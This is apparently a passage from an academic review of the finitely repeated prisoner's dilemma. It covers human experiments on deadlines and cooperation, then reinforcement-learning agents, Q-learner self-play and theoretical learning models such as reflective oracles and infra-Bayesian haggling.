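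Behaviour also moved closer to the theory's predictions as people gained experience. In the fixed games, cooperation started above 20 per cent and then fell, while in some of the random-ending treatments people learned to cooperate more. Dal Bó suggests that people rarely meet a clearly defined last round in everyday life, so some bring habits suited to open-ended relationships into the laboratory.

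### Why longer games start more cooperatively

Dal Bó's fixed-length games were very short. In longer games of eight or ten rounds, people often cooperate more at the start of each game as they gain experience. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 participants, then ran twelve sessions of their own with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 matches, each a complete repeated game with one partner.

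Embrey and colleagues tested an alternative to the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they cannot reason backwards through so many rounds. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben will play either grim trigger or always defect, and she chooses between the same two strategies. The alternative explanation depends on how likely Ann must think Ben is to play grim trigger before she prefers to play it too.

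In the standard game with ten rounds, grim trigger earns her 30 against grim trigger and 9 against always defect. Always defecting earns her 14 and 10. If p is the probability that Ben plays grim trigger, she is indifferent when

30p + 9(1 − p) = 14p + 10(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/17, or about 6 per cent. In a four-round game, she would need 20 per cent. A longer game multiplies the gains from mutual cooperation, but a grim-trigger player can still be exploited only once.

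For any payoffs, the required probability is

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

where H is the number of rounds, g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating against a defector. Both are measured in units of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so g is also the remaining-weight ratio that grim trigger needs.

This required probability depends only on the total weight of the rounds, not on how it is spread across them. With δ = 0.9 and no last round, Ann's four totals are again 30, 9, 14 and 10, and she again needs 1/17. The required probability is therefore the same for a known deadline and a random ending with the same expected length. Dal Bó's participants behaved differently in the first round under the two conditions, so it can't be the whole explanation of first-round behaviour.

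In the new experiment, mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" game, a player got 63 for defecting against a cooperator and 22 for cooperating against a defector. In the "difficult" game, these payoffs were 87 and 5. Embrey and colleagues chose them so that the difficult game with eight rounds and the easy game with four required exactly the same probability:

| Game | Required probability | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
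|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |

First-round cooperation didn't differ significantly between the two middle rows, although one game lasted four rounds and the other eight. People seem to have responded to what cooperation could earn them and how much they risked by trying it. If they had cooperated simply because backward induction is harder over more rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

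### Threshold strategies

Earlier studies disagreed about what people learn in these games. Selten and Stoecker (1986) reported that defection began earlier as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller (1993) reported that it began later. Embrey and colleagues explain the disagreement with what they call threshold strategies. A player with threshold m cooperates until round m or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for the rest of the game. Always defect has a threshold of 1, and grim trigger has a threshold beyond the last round.

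People need time to learn to play a threshold strategy. At first, many switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. In the new experiment, 60 per cent of play was consistent with a threshold strategy in the first match and 85 per cent in the last. In the earlier experiments, the share rose from 52 to 79 per cent.

This learning can look like growing cooperation even if nobody becomes more cooperative. Suppose a player plans to cooperate for four rounds and defect from the fifth, but at first follows the plan correctly only 60 per cent of the time. As the mistakes disappear, the average first defection comes later, although the plan hasn't changed.

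Once people use thresholds, a second process has the opposite effect, making cooperation end earlier. The best reply to a partner with threshold 8 is a threshold of 7, the best reply to that is 6, and so on. Through experience, people carry out backward induction one step at a time. In the easy eight-round game, the average round of first defection hardly changed between the first and second halves of the session. But among pairs who cooperated in round 1, cooperation broke down about one round earlier for every ten matches played.

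Thirty matches are too few to show where cooperation ends up, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80 per cent by the end of the simulation, but cooperation had fallen to 20 per cent in round 4 and 9 per cent in round 5, and it was still declining slowly. In the other three games, cooperation soon dropped below 10 per cent.

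The difference in speed seems to come from the payoffs rather than the people. When the simulated participants from the easy eight-round game played with the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 matches. In the easy game, several thresholds gave nearly the same payoff, so choosing one that was slightly too late reduced earnings only slightly. Removing the most cooperative participants from the simulation sped up the unravelling only a little, which suggests that the doubts about the other player that reputation models rely on play a limited role. These results extrapolate far beyond the observed play, and Embrey and colleagues don't rule out that cooperation eventually settles at a positive level.

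### When players can react within a second

With eight rounds, a player who defects first has a whole round before the other can respond. Friedman and Oprea (2012) shortened that delay in *A Continuous Dilemma*. Their participants played for 60 seconds with a clock on the screen and could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment, earning points continuously. Other participants played for 60 seconds divided into eight steps, or made a single choice.

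Mutual cooperation paid 10 and cooperating against a defector paid 0. The other two payoffs varied, as the table shows. A player in the continuous game typically answered a defection after 0.62 seconds. With this reaction time, it is possible to work out how close to the end defecting has to be before it earns more than cooperating throughout against grim trigger. The median rates of mutual cooperation are for the last 20 of 32 matches:

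| Temptation, mutual defection | Defecting pays in the last … of eight steps | Median cooperation, eight steps | Defecting pays in the last … seconds | Median cooperation, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 1 | 75% | 1.0 | 93.1% |
| 18, 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 89.0% |
| 14, 8 | 2 | 0% | 1.9 | 90.5% |
| 18, 8 | 4 | 0% | 3.1 | 81.1% |

The 38 participants in the continuous sessions knew the deadline to the second and usually cooperated until just before it. The median pair last cooperated 0.4 seconds before the end with the most favourable payoffs and 2.5 seconds before the end with the least favourable. When people had to make a single choice for the whole minute, the median cooperation rate was zero for all four sets of payoffs.

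The second and third rows show that cooperation depends on more than the size of the gain from defecting in the last step. With eight steps, defecting is profitable for equally long in both games, and the last-step gain is smaller in the third row. Yet median cooperation was zero in the third row and 50 per cent in the second. Mutual defection gives each player 8 per step in the third row's game, so a player who tries to cooperate risks a lot for a possible improvement of 2 per step. By the measure of Embrey and colleagues, grim trigger is worth playing in the third row only if the other player is at least 44 per cent likely to play it too, compared with 11 per cent in the second.

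Fast reactions reduce both the temptation and the risk. Suppose Ann plans to cooperate to the end and Ben defects before she does. Compared with her best reply, which is to defect just before him, she loses

(temptation + mutual defection − 10) × reaction time

with the reaction time as a fraction of the match. With payoffs of 18 and 8, this is 2 points in eight steps but only about 0.16 points in continuous time, out of the 10 that full cooperation earns. The loss doesn't depend on how much later she had planned to defect. If she defects much too early, however, she gives up the benefit of cooperation for all the time in between. Staying too long is therefore cheap, and leaving too soon can be expensive.

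From this, Friedman and Oprea derived a class of ε-equilibria in which the cooperation rate falls linearly as reaction time grows. In further sessions with 2 to 60 steps, cooperation followed this pattern closely. It was close to the continuous-time level with one-second steps and not far above zero with two steps. They acknowledge that many other ε-equilibria exist, so the theory doesn't single out this result.

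### Experience can postpone the end

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, combined fast reactions with Dal Bó's comparison of endings. At the University of Bologna, 240 people played games in which they could change their move about six times per second. Each second of mutual cooperation paid 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a player who defected against a cooperator gained 2 and the cooperator lost 2. In the main treatments, games lasted 20 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average:

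| | Mean cooperation, known ending | Mean cooperation, random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |

In the short games, a known deadline led to more cooperation than a random ending, the opposite of Dal Bó's result. In the long games, the type of ending made no significant difference.

People stopped cooperating shortly before a known deadline, but they learned to stop later. In the 60-second matches, pairs who had been cooperating switched to defection for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six matches and 7.1 seconds before the end in the last five. In the 20-second matches, the switch moved from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds before the end.

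A smaller last-round gain doesn't seem to fully explain why experience moved defection earlier in one experiment and later in the other, because the gains were similar. In the easy eight-round game of Embrey and colleagues, defecting only in the last round adds 12 points to 408, or 2.9 per cent. If the players in Bologna reacted as fast as those of Friedman and Oprea, a well-timed defection at the end of a 20-second match added about 3.1 per cent.

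In the eight-round game, players can defect exactly one round before their partner. Continuous time has no last round and no next-earlier moment, so the theoretical argument for unravelling has no first step. Bigoni and colleagues also found that people came to respond faster to defections, but defection still moved later after accounting for this. The data cover 23 matches, so they do not show whether the trend would eventually reverse.

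Cooperation was low in short games with a random ending, even though the threat of punishment was strong there too. Bigoni and colleagues attribute this to learning. Some of these games ended almost immediately, before a cooperator could respond to a defector, which made defecting look successful. Averaged over games, always defecting against a conditional cooperator earned 0.48 points per second with the random ending and 0.14 with the known ending, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

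Fixed and random endings give nearly the same total points: defecting against a conditional cooperator earns about 3 points per match, and mutual cooperation earns an expected 20. The random ending is worse for cooperation only if people judge a strategy by how well individual matches went. An additional treatment supports this account. Its matches had the same varying lengths as the short random ones, but players knew each length in advance. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that not knowing the length slowed the move to cooperation more than the variation in length did.

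### Payoffs that shrink from round to round

Unlike these experiments, Chakraborty's *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* changed the relative weights of the rounds before a fixed deadline, by shrinking the payoffs from round to round. Every match had five rounds. In round 1, mutual cooperation paid 2,000, mutual defection 1,200, defecting against a cooperator 2,600 and cooperating against a defector 200. In each later round, each payoff was δ times its value in the previous round.

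For a player who cares only about money, this is geometric discounting with a cut-off, and δ = 1 is step-function discounting. Grim trigger's threat works in round 1 if the remaining-weight ratio is at least 600/800 = 0.75. Of the four values of δ in the experiment, two pass this test:

| | δ = 1 | δ = 3/4 | δ = 3/8 | δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining-weight ratio in round 1 | 4 | 2.05 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
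| Gain from defecting against a cooperator in round 5, in points | 600 | 190 | 12 | 2.3 |
| First-round cooperation | 33.7% | 26.1% | 20.1% | 17.4% |
| Last-round cooperation | 9.9% | 6.1% | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These cooperation rates come from 132 students who each played two matches at every value of δ. In the main sessions, 90 others played eight matches at a single value. They cooperated in 41 per cent of first rounds at δ = 3/4 and in 27 per cent at δ = 1/4. In the last round, they cooperated less at δ = 3/4 (12 per cent) than at δ = 1/4 (23 per cent).

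The first-round results fit the theory, since the future is worth less when payoffs shrink faster. At δ = 1/4, a player who wants only money should always defect, whatever the partner's strategy. Defecting in round 1 gains at least 600 points. The partner's later behaviour can change the player's payoff by at most 1,400 points per round before discounting. All later rounds together carry about 0.33 times the weight of the first, so the most they could change is about 465 points. A player can see this by comparing today's gain with everything that could follow, without using backward induction. First-round cooperation at δ = 1/4 fell from 48 per cent in the first match to 10 per cent in the eighth, while at δ = 3/4 it fell only from 43 to 38 per cent.

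Chakraborty's design doesn't isolate the effect of the weights' shape, because a lower δ also reduces their total, from 5 at δ = 1 to about 3 at δ = 3/4. Dal Bó's comparison holds the expected total constant, but its players also face a different kind of uncertainty.

The rise in last-round cooperation at low δ is harder to explain with money alone. Three hundred points were worth one Canadian dollar, so defecting in round 5 gained 2 dollars at δ = 1 and less than a cent at δ = 1/4. People still seem to have paid attention at δ = 1/4, because their choices were far from random and depended on what their partners had done. In rounds 4 and 5, they cooperated in 61 per cent of cases if the partner had just cooperated, and in only 12 per cent if the partner had just defected. After mutual cooperation in round 4, they cooperated in round 5 in 93 per cent of cases.

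Chakraborty therefore compared several motives, each combined with uncertainty about the partner's strategy. He estimated that 40 to 49 per cent of participants were selfish, 36 to 45 per cent got extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation itself, 6 to 20 per cent valued the partner's earnings, and hardly anyone felt a duty to cooperate regardless of what the partner did. If the satisfaction from mutual cooperation stays the same while the payoffs shrink, it eventually outweighs the gain from defecting.

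Shrinking payoffs differ from impatience here, because an impatient player values the last round at full size once it arrives. In Chakraborty's game with a low δ, the last round is worth almost nothing even when it arrives, so last-round cooperation passes even the contemporaneous test with only a small tolerance.

### Playing against a known grim trigger

When two people play each other, one may defect because they doubt their partner rather than because of how they view the future. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed those doubts by having people play against a computer they knew would follow grim trigger. Mutual cooperation paid 75, mutual defection 30, defecting against a cooperator 120 and cooperating against a defector 15. The continuation probability δ was constant within each game, and the players knew it. To earn as much as possible, a player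 should cooperate in every round if δ is above 1/2 and defect in every round if it is below.

First-round cooperation rose steeply with δ. Among students in the first laboratory group, it was 10 per cent at δ = 0.1 and 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. Among online workers, it rose from 26 to 74 per cent. In a second group of students, who faced higher values of δ, it reached 78 per cent at δ = 0.85.

Over whole games, however, people did much worse. Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants in the three groups made the best choice every time. Between 40 and 54 per cent cooperated at least once after they had already defected, even though they knew the computer would never cooperate again. These mistakes became less common with experience but didn't disappear.

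Another mistake, which Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing", became more common. Many players began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. This would be sensible with a known deadline, but when the game is equally likely to end after every round, a player who was right to cooperate in round 1 is right to continue. Duffy and colleagues hadn't expected it, and they point out that in games between two people it would be easy to mistake for an error or distrust.

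### Do people treat long games as endless?

Rubinstein held that players may perceive a game with a known end as endless. Benoît and Krishna objected that players usually stop cooperating near the end.

The experiments support Rubinstein's view for the early part of a long game. Bigoni and colleagues found the same average cooperation in 60-second games whether or not players knew when the game would end. They also cite Normann and Wallace (2012), in which the ending rules differed only after 22 rounds and did not significantly affect cooperation rates. In the easy eight-round game of Embrey and colleagues, experienced players cooperated nearly 90 per cent of the time at the start, as they might in a game with no known end.

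Those same players cooperated only 3 per cent of the time in the last round. A threshold strategy depends on the number of rounds left, so people who use one can't be treating the game as endless. They also defected earlier as they gained experience, which they would have no reason to do if they misperceived the end. Even in continuous time, where cooperation lasted longest, it collapsed in the final seconds. On this point, the evidence favours Benoît and Krishna.

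In games as short as Dal Bó's, the known ending reduced cooperation even in round 1. A model that fits all of these results would have to give the deadline more weight as it gets closer, instead of classifying the whole game as finite or endless. It would also have to account for the opposite mistake of treating an open-ended game as if it had a deadline, as players did when they tried to guess the last round against the computer.

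## Learning algorithms and formal models of AI agents

People in an experiment either know when a game will end or have to guess. Designers set the horizon for a program that learns from rewards, but a small programming choice can give it a different horizon than they intended.

### Where a learner's horizon comes from

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a situation, called a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. It gradually changes its behaviour to raise the total reward it expects. How far ahead that total reaches depends on the discount factor γ, which plays the same role as δ, and on the length of a training episode, after which the environment starts afresh.

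*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that in a fixed episode of N rounds, the agent's objective doesn't extend beyond the time limit. Without discounting, the weights on the rounds therefore form a step function, equal through round N and zero afterwards. With a discount factor, the weights are geometric through round N and zero afterwards.

Many learning algorithms use bootstrapping, which estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus δ times the estimated value of the next state, instead of adding up a whole stream of rewards. When an episode reaches its time limit, the program needs a value for the state that would have come next. That value is 0 if the program treats the limit as a true ending, but if it treats the limit as an interruption, it uses its usual estimate, as though play continued.

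Suppose Ann is a learning agent with δ = 0.9 who plays ten-round episodes against grim trigger, and she reaches round 10 with no defections. If the game truly ends there, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5, so she learns to defect. If the limit only interrupts an endless game, endless cooperation is worth 30 and endless mutual defection is worth 10. Cooperating in round 10 is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so she learns to cooperate.

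It also matters whether Ann can see which round it is. Suppose that her input contains only the moves of the previous round, and that she treats the limit as a true ending and doesn't discount. While both players cooperate, the state "both just cooperated" comes up in rounds 2 to 10, and the episode ends after one of those nine rounds. Her estimate V of the state's value then settles where

V = 3 + (8/9) × V

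which gives 27. This is the value of cooperating in a game that always has an 8/9 chance of continuing. Ann can't learn to defect only in round 10, because round 10 looks the same to her as round 5. Always cooperating earns her 30 and always defecting 14, so she cooperates to the end, much like the automata with too few states to count the rounds.

| Does the agent see the round? | How it treats the time limit | Game it learns | Best reply to grim trigger in the standard game |
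|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True ending, no discounting | Ten rounds with equal weights | Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect |
| No | True ending, no discounting | Roughly, a constant chance of ending | Cooperate throughout |
| Yes or no | Interruption, δ = 0.9 | Endless, with geometric weights | Cooperate throughout |

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends showing the agent the remaining time if the task itself ends at the limit. If the limit is there only to give the agent more varied experience, the paper recommends estimating value beyond it. In a small grid world with two goals, an agent trained this way learned to go for the more rewarding goal.

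### Fixed episodes in a climate simulator

In *AI4GCC*, Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) discuss a competition to design negotiation protocols for climate policy. Learning agents represent countries in a simulator. In each period, a country divides its output among investment, consumption and reducing its effect on the climate. Only consumption directly earns the agents reward, so each country has an incentive to leave climate protection to the others.

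Jiralerspong and Gidel warn that fixed-length episodes could undermine cooperation in such a simulator. They give the backward-induction argument for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and suggest drawing each episode's length at random, for example from a geometric distribution.

The backward induction argument applies to perfectly rational agents who know when the episode will end. A trained agent has to learn by trial and error that defecting in the last round increases its reward, then that defecting one round earlier does too, and so on. It can only do this if its input includes the time remaining. A simulator that draws episode lengths at random still needs a maximum length, but if episodes rarely reach it, the agents get little experience of the last round and may never learn to exploit it.

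Jiralerspong and Gidel's experiment uses an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't test the effect of a deadline. Mutual cooperation paid 4, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5 and cooperating against a defector 0. The agents could see only the previous round's moves. An agent trained against tit for tat learned to cooperate regardless of those moves, so other opponents could exploit it. An agent trained against itself soon always defected. It settled on defection even though equilibria with higher payoffs existed, since grim trigger is an equilibrium with these payoffs for any δ of at least 1/4.

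They also propose a practical test for whether trained agents have reached an equilibrium. The experimenter freezes all the agents, then trains a new agent in the place of one of them. If the new agent earns substantially more than the one it replaced, the original agents were not in equilibrium. The extra earnings are a lower bound on the smallest ε for which the original agents form an ε-equilibrium, since training may miss the best deviation.

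### Two Q-learners with one table

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, stores its estimates in a table. In the simplest version for the prisoner's dilemma, the table has one row for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round and one column for each move. Each entry estimates the discounted total that the player will get by making that move now and the best moves afterwards. After every round, the algorithm shifts the entry for the move it just made a little towards

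payoff + δ × best entry in the new row

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse the case where both players use the same table. Only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov are stable in this case, which excludes tit for tat. A Pavlov player, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

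Pavlov punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. A defector therefore gains in one round and loses in the next. For Pavlov to be stable, the discount factor δ must exceed the gain from defecting divided by the loss from the round of punishment. In the standard game this fraction is 2/2 = 1, so no δ below 1 is enough. Bertrand and colleagues use payoffs for which the fraction is 0.125 in most of their experiments, with δ = 0.6, which meets this condition.

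They prove that two players who start by always defecting can learn Pavlov if some of the table's initial entries are optimistic enough. The standard payoffs with δ = 0.9 show the steps when neither player ever makes a random move:

- Both players defect, and the entry for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 10, the value of defecting for ever. Suppose the entry for cooperating in that row starts at 15. Once the defection entry falls below 15, both players cooperate.
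- The players now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards about 19.5. If the entry for cooperating in that row starts at 25, both players eventually switch to cooperation here too.
- The players cooperate in every round, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 25 towards 30, so they have no reason to switch back.

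In general, the first cooperation entry must start between 10 and 19.5, and the second between 19.5 and 30. In the simulations, the players fail to learn Pavlov if the initial values violate any of the conditions. Initial beliefs about untried moves therefore determine whether the players cooperate or defect, although they do not affect whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

The temptation payoff of 5 never enters these steps because the players share a table and start from the same situation, so they always make the same move and neither ever defects alone. Bertrand and colleagues assume that δ is high enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium. Without random moves, however, the same steps lead to permanent cooperation in the standard game, even though two Pavlov players are not in equilibrium there at any δ below 1.

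In practice, Q-learners make some random moves to explore. For this case, Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if random moves are rare and each update is small. They count the alternating strategy as cooperative, although two players who use it cooperate only every other round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, players who made a random move 20 per cent of the time never learned to cooperate.

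A neural-network version also learned Pavlov after initial training against a random opponent. Bertrand and colleagues consider the shared table the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations in which players with separate tables kept switching between strategies but played mostly Pavlov on average.

A shared table could even lead to cooperation in the last round of an episode of fixed length. Suppose the table also records the round number and the players make no random moves. In round 10, both get 1 if they defect and 3 if they cooperate. If the initial entry for cooperating is above 1, they will eventually try cooperating and stay with it. Random moves would disrupt this cooperation, because a player who happened to defect alone would discover the payoff of 5.

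### Separate Q-learners compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners, each with its own table, with people playing the same infinitely repeated games. Mutual defection paid 25, defecting against a cooperator paid 50, and cooperating against a defector paid 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For people, δ was the probability that the game continued after each round.

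The same two programs played each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds or they had played a billion rounds in total. Kasberger and colleagues then measured cooperation over 1,000 further rounds and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each setting. The human data came from earlier experiments and 240 new participants.

In the main version of the experiment, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The algorithms never cooperated in more than 60 per cent of rounds, while people reached rates of up to 90 per cent. The table shows by how many percentage points human cooperation exceeded that of the algorithms, with the usual amount of random exploration during training and with fifty times as much:

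| δ | Reward 40, usual exploration | Reward 40, more exploration | Reward 48, usual exploration | Reward 48, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 42.4 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 40.6 | 60.2 | 22.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 27.2 | −2.2 | 27.8 | −3.5 |

With a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 per cent. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game if the remaining-weight ratio is at least 10/15, or about 0.67, and the actual ratio is 3. A player who thinks the other is at least 27 per cent likely to use grim trigger does better by using it than by always defecting. A lack of incentive to cooperate therefore can't explain why the algorithms defected.

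The algorithms generally cooperated more at higher values of δ, as theory would suggest. But with a reward of 48, both people and algorithms cooperated less at δ = 0.95 than at 0.9. An experiment that raises δ changes both the incentive to cooperate and the speed at which the algorithms learn. Under permanent cooperation, each update in the main version closes 7.5 per cent of the remaining gap between an entry and its final value at δ = 0.5, but only 0.75 per cent at δ = 0.95.

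Algorithms that often cooperated used tit for tat and Pavlov but hardly ever grim trigger, whereas people mostly used tit for tat and grim trigger and rarely Pavlov. Some algorithms settled on cooperating only after mutual defection, a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues describe as previously undocumented. Bertrand and colleagues' players adopt the same alternating strategy before reaching Pavlov. When the algorithms changed partners within larger groups during training, this strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common.

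Q-learners can cooperate even if they remember nothing about earlier rounds. Such players can't punish a defection, so always defecting is their only equilibrium. Kasberger and colleagues cite research that attributes this cooperation to coupling between the two players' estimates, which sometimes leads both players to cooperate at the same time. An observer who sees two algorithms cooperate therefore can't conclude that a threat of punishment sustains their cooperation. To find out, the observer would have to make one of them defect and see how the other responds.

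### How far ahead an agent needs to look

Theorists also study idealised agents that can face any environment from a very large class. These agents start with beliefs about which environment they are in, update them as they go and choose actions to maximise a weighted sum of rewards. An agent's effective horizon describes how far ahead it needs to plan. For a tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of rounds, counting the current one, after which at most a share ε of the remaining weight is left. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, three kinds of weights give very different horizons:

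| Weights | Effective horizon in round 1 | In round 10 | In round 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, δ = 0.9 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Equal weights, N = 100 | 95 | 87 | 10 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 12 | about 180 | about 1,720 |

Games with the same remaining-weight ratio can have different effective horizons. In round 1, the ratio is the same for a geometric game with δ = 0.9 and a game with ten equally weighted rounds, but the effective horizon is 29 rounds in the geometric game and 10 in the other.

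A finite game that is only as long as an agent's effective horizon may have different equilibria from the endless game, even though the agent loses little by ignoring what happens after that horizon. A stochastic game is a repeated game in which the players' actions can also change the situation they face next. *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) approximates an endless stochastic game by dividing it into episodes of M rounds and letting strategies depend on the current situation and the position within the episode.

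Suppose no player can gain more than a total of e by deviating within one episode, whatever situation it starts in. Let s be the largest difference that the starting situation makes to a player's payoff from the episode. Sayin proves that when the players repeat these strategies for ever, the most anyone can gain per round by deviating is

(s + e)/M

for long-run averages, and

(δᴹ × s + e) × (1 − δ)/(1 − δᴹ)

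for normalised geometric payoffs. Longer episodes make both bounds smaller, and in the geometric case the part that depends on s shrinks exponentially.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the situation never changes, so s is 0. In the exact equilibrium (e = 0) of a ten-round episode, both players defect in every round, and repeating this forever is an exact equilibrium of the endless game. Sayin's method therefore finds an equilibrium but misses all the cooperative ones, because those depend on players remembering what happened in earlier episodes, which the method's strategies don't take into account.

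### Predicting an opponent who is also learning

An idealised agent learns about its opponent by starting with a range of hypotheses and dropping those that don't fit. This works only if its initial beliefs give positive probability to what the opponent actually does. Researchers call this requirement a grain of truth, and they call the difficulty of meeting it, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer first observed, the grain-of-truth problem.

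The problem arises because the opponent is learning too. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other plays either tit for tat or always defect, and that tit for tat is likely enough to make cooperating at first worth the risk. Ann's best plan is to cooperate in round 1, then cooperate forever if Ben did and defect forever if he didn't. Ben plans the same. This plan is neither tit for tat nor always defect, so each player has ruled out the strategy the other is using.

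This does no harm in the example, because both players cooperate and each looks like a tit-for-tat player to the other. But if Ann adds Ben's plan to her hypotheses, her own best plan may change, and Ben would then have to add her new plan to his. If the players are equally complex, neither can generally include a full description of the other among their hypotheses.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in 2016 using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if that program consults the oracle itself. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in some borderline cases. Agents with access to the oracle can reason about a class of opponents that includes agents like themselves. Leike and colleagues showed that such agents learn to play approximate equilibria if they repeatedly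 pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act on it for a while.

One objection is that many different reflective oracles are possible and all the agents have to use the same one, so the solution assumes a good deal of coordination before the game begins. Convergence also describes what happens as the number of rounds grows, so it requires weights that stay positive in every round and doesn't apply to a single game that ends in round 40. Agents that learn to play an equilibrium don't necessarily learn to cooperate, since always defecting is also an equilibrium.

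### Why learning theory lets δ approach 1

An agent that doesn't know its opponent has to experiment, which can lower its early payoffs. With δ = 0.9, the first ten rounds carry 65 per cent of the total weight, so an agent that spends them experimenting may do badly however well it plays later. With δ = 0.999, the same ten rounds carry only 1 per cent. Learning theorists therefore often ask how well an agent does as δ approaches 1, because the effect of any fixed number of mistakes on its discounted average payoff then shrinks to zero.

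Infra-Bayesian haggling, a proposal based on an idea by AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, takes this approach. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. For example, a hypothesis about Ben might specify that he will cooperate after certain moves by Ann but give no probabilities for what he does otherwise.

In the proposed algorithm, each player starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the other. The player narrows these to the ones that fit the play so far, and then to those with the highest predicted payoff. The player picks one of these at random according to their prior probabilities, acts on it until later play contradicts it, and then picks again.

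In the standard game, Ann and Ben would each begin with the optimistic hypothesis that the other always cooperates, in which case defecting would earn them 5 per round. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. Next they might try hypotheses under which they could earn 4.5 per round. For Ann, one such hypothesis is that Ben always cooperates as long as she cooperates in one round out of four. They keep lowering their demands until the demands are compatible, for example at 3 each.

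Besides making compatible demands, the players have to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, the hypotheses that the other player will cooperate after a particular sequence of moves. Each player tries one password after another until both happen to finish one together.

There is a proof for one part of the proposal. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true of its opponent, then as δ approaches 1, the agent's normalised payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. For any given δ, the shortfall is at most

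3 × (1 − δ) × h × n² × r

where h is the number of hypotheses, n is the largest number of states in any of them and r is the largest difference between two payoffs. With ten hypotheses of up to three states each and payoffs between 0 and 5, the bound is 135 at δ = 0.9, which is useless for payoffs that never exceed 5. At δ = 0.9999 it is 0.135.

It is still a conjecture that the players end up cooperating. For two players, the conjecture is that play settles into a cycle. Either the outcome is close to efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse, or one player gets only what they can guarantee themselves while the other plays a best reply. The argument for this is informal, and it also suggests that very different initial beliefs can prevent cooperation. If Ann runs out of ambitious hypotheses long before Ben does, she lowers her demands much faster,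 and the most likely result is mutual defection. With three or more players, even the informal argument doesn't imply an efficient outcome.

The proof also requires that, under every hypothesis, the agent can always return to the starting point. This rules out grim trigger, since a single experimental defection against it would end cooperation permanently. Permanent punishment sustains cooperation at lower values of δ than milder punishments do, but an agent that doesn't yet know its opponent can't safely test for it.

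A game with geometric discounting has no last round at any δ. As δ → 1, the average payoff lost to learning goes to zero. This loss also becomes small in a long game with a deadline, since ten rounds of experimenting in a game of N equally weighted rounds lower the average payoff per round by at most 50/N. But that game still has a last round, so results for δ approaching 1 can't show how learners would behave before a known deadline, however distant.

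A deadline also poses a learning problem that these results don't cover. In a single long game, the last round happens only once, so an agent can't learn from experience how its opponent behaves there. If the agent instead trains on many episodes of the same length, it reaches the last round in each one and can learn to defect there. Agents can therefore behave differently in a ten-round game after playing it many times than they did the first time.

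### Agents that treat their own choice as evidence

Most models keep an agent separate from the world it tries to predict. In models of embedded agents, the agent is part of that world and has to predict its own actions too. If Ann knows that Ben runs a program much like hers, she may treat her choice as evidence of his.

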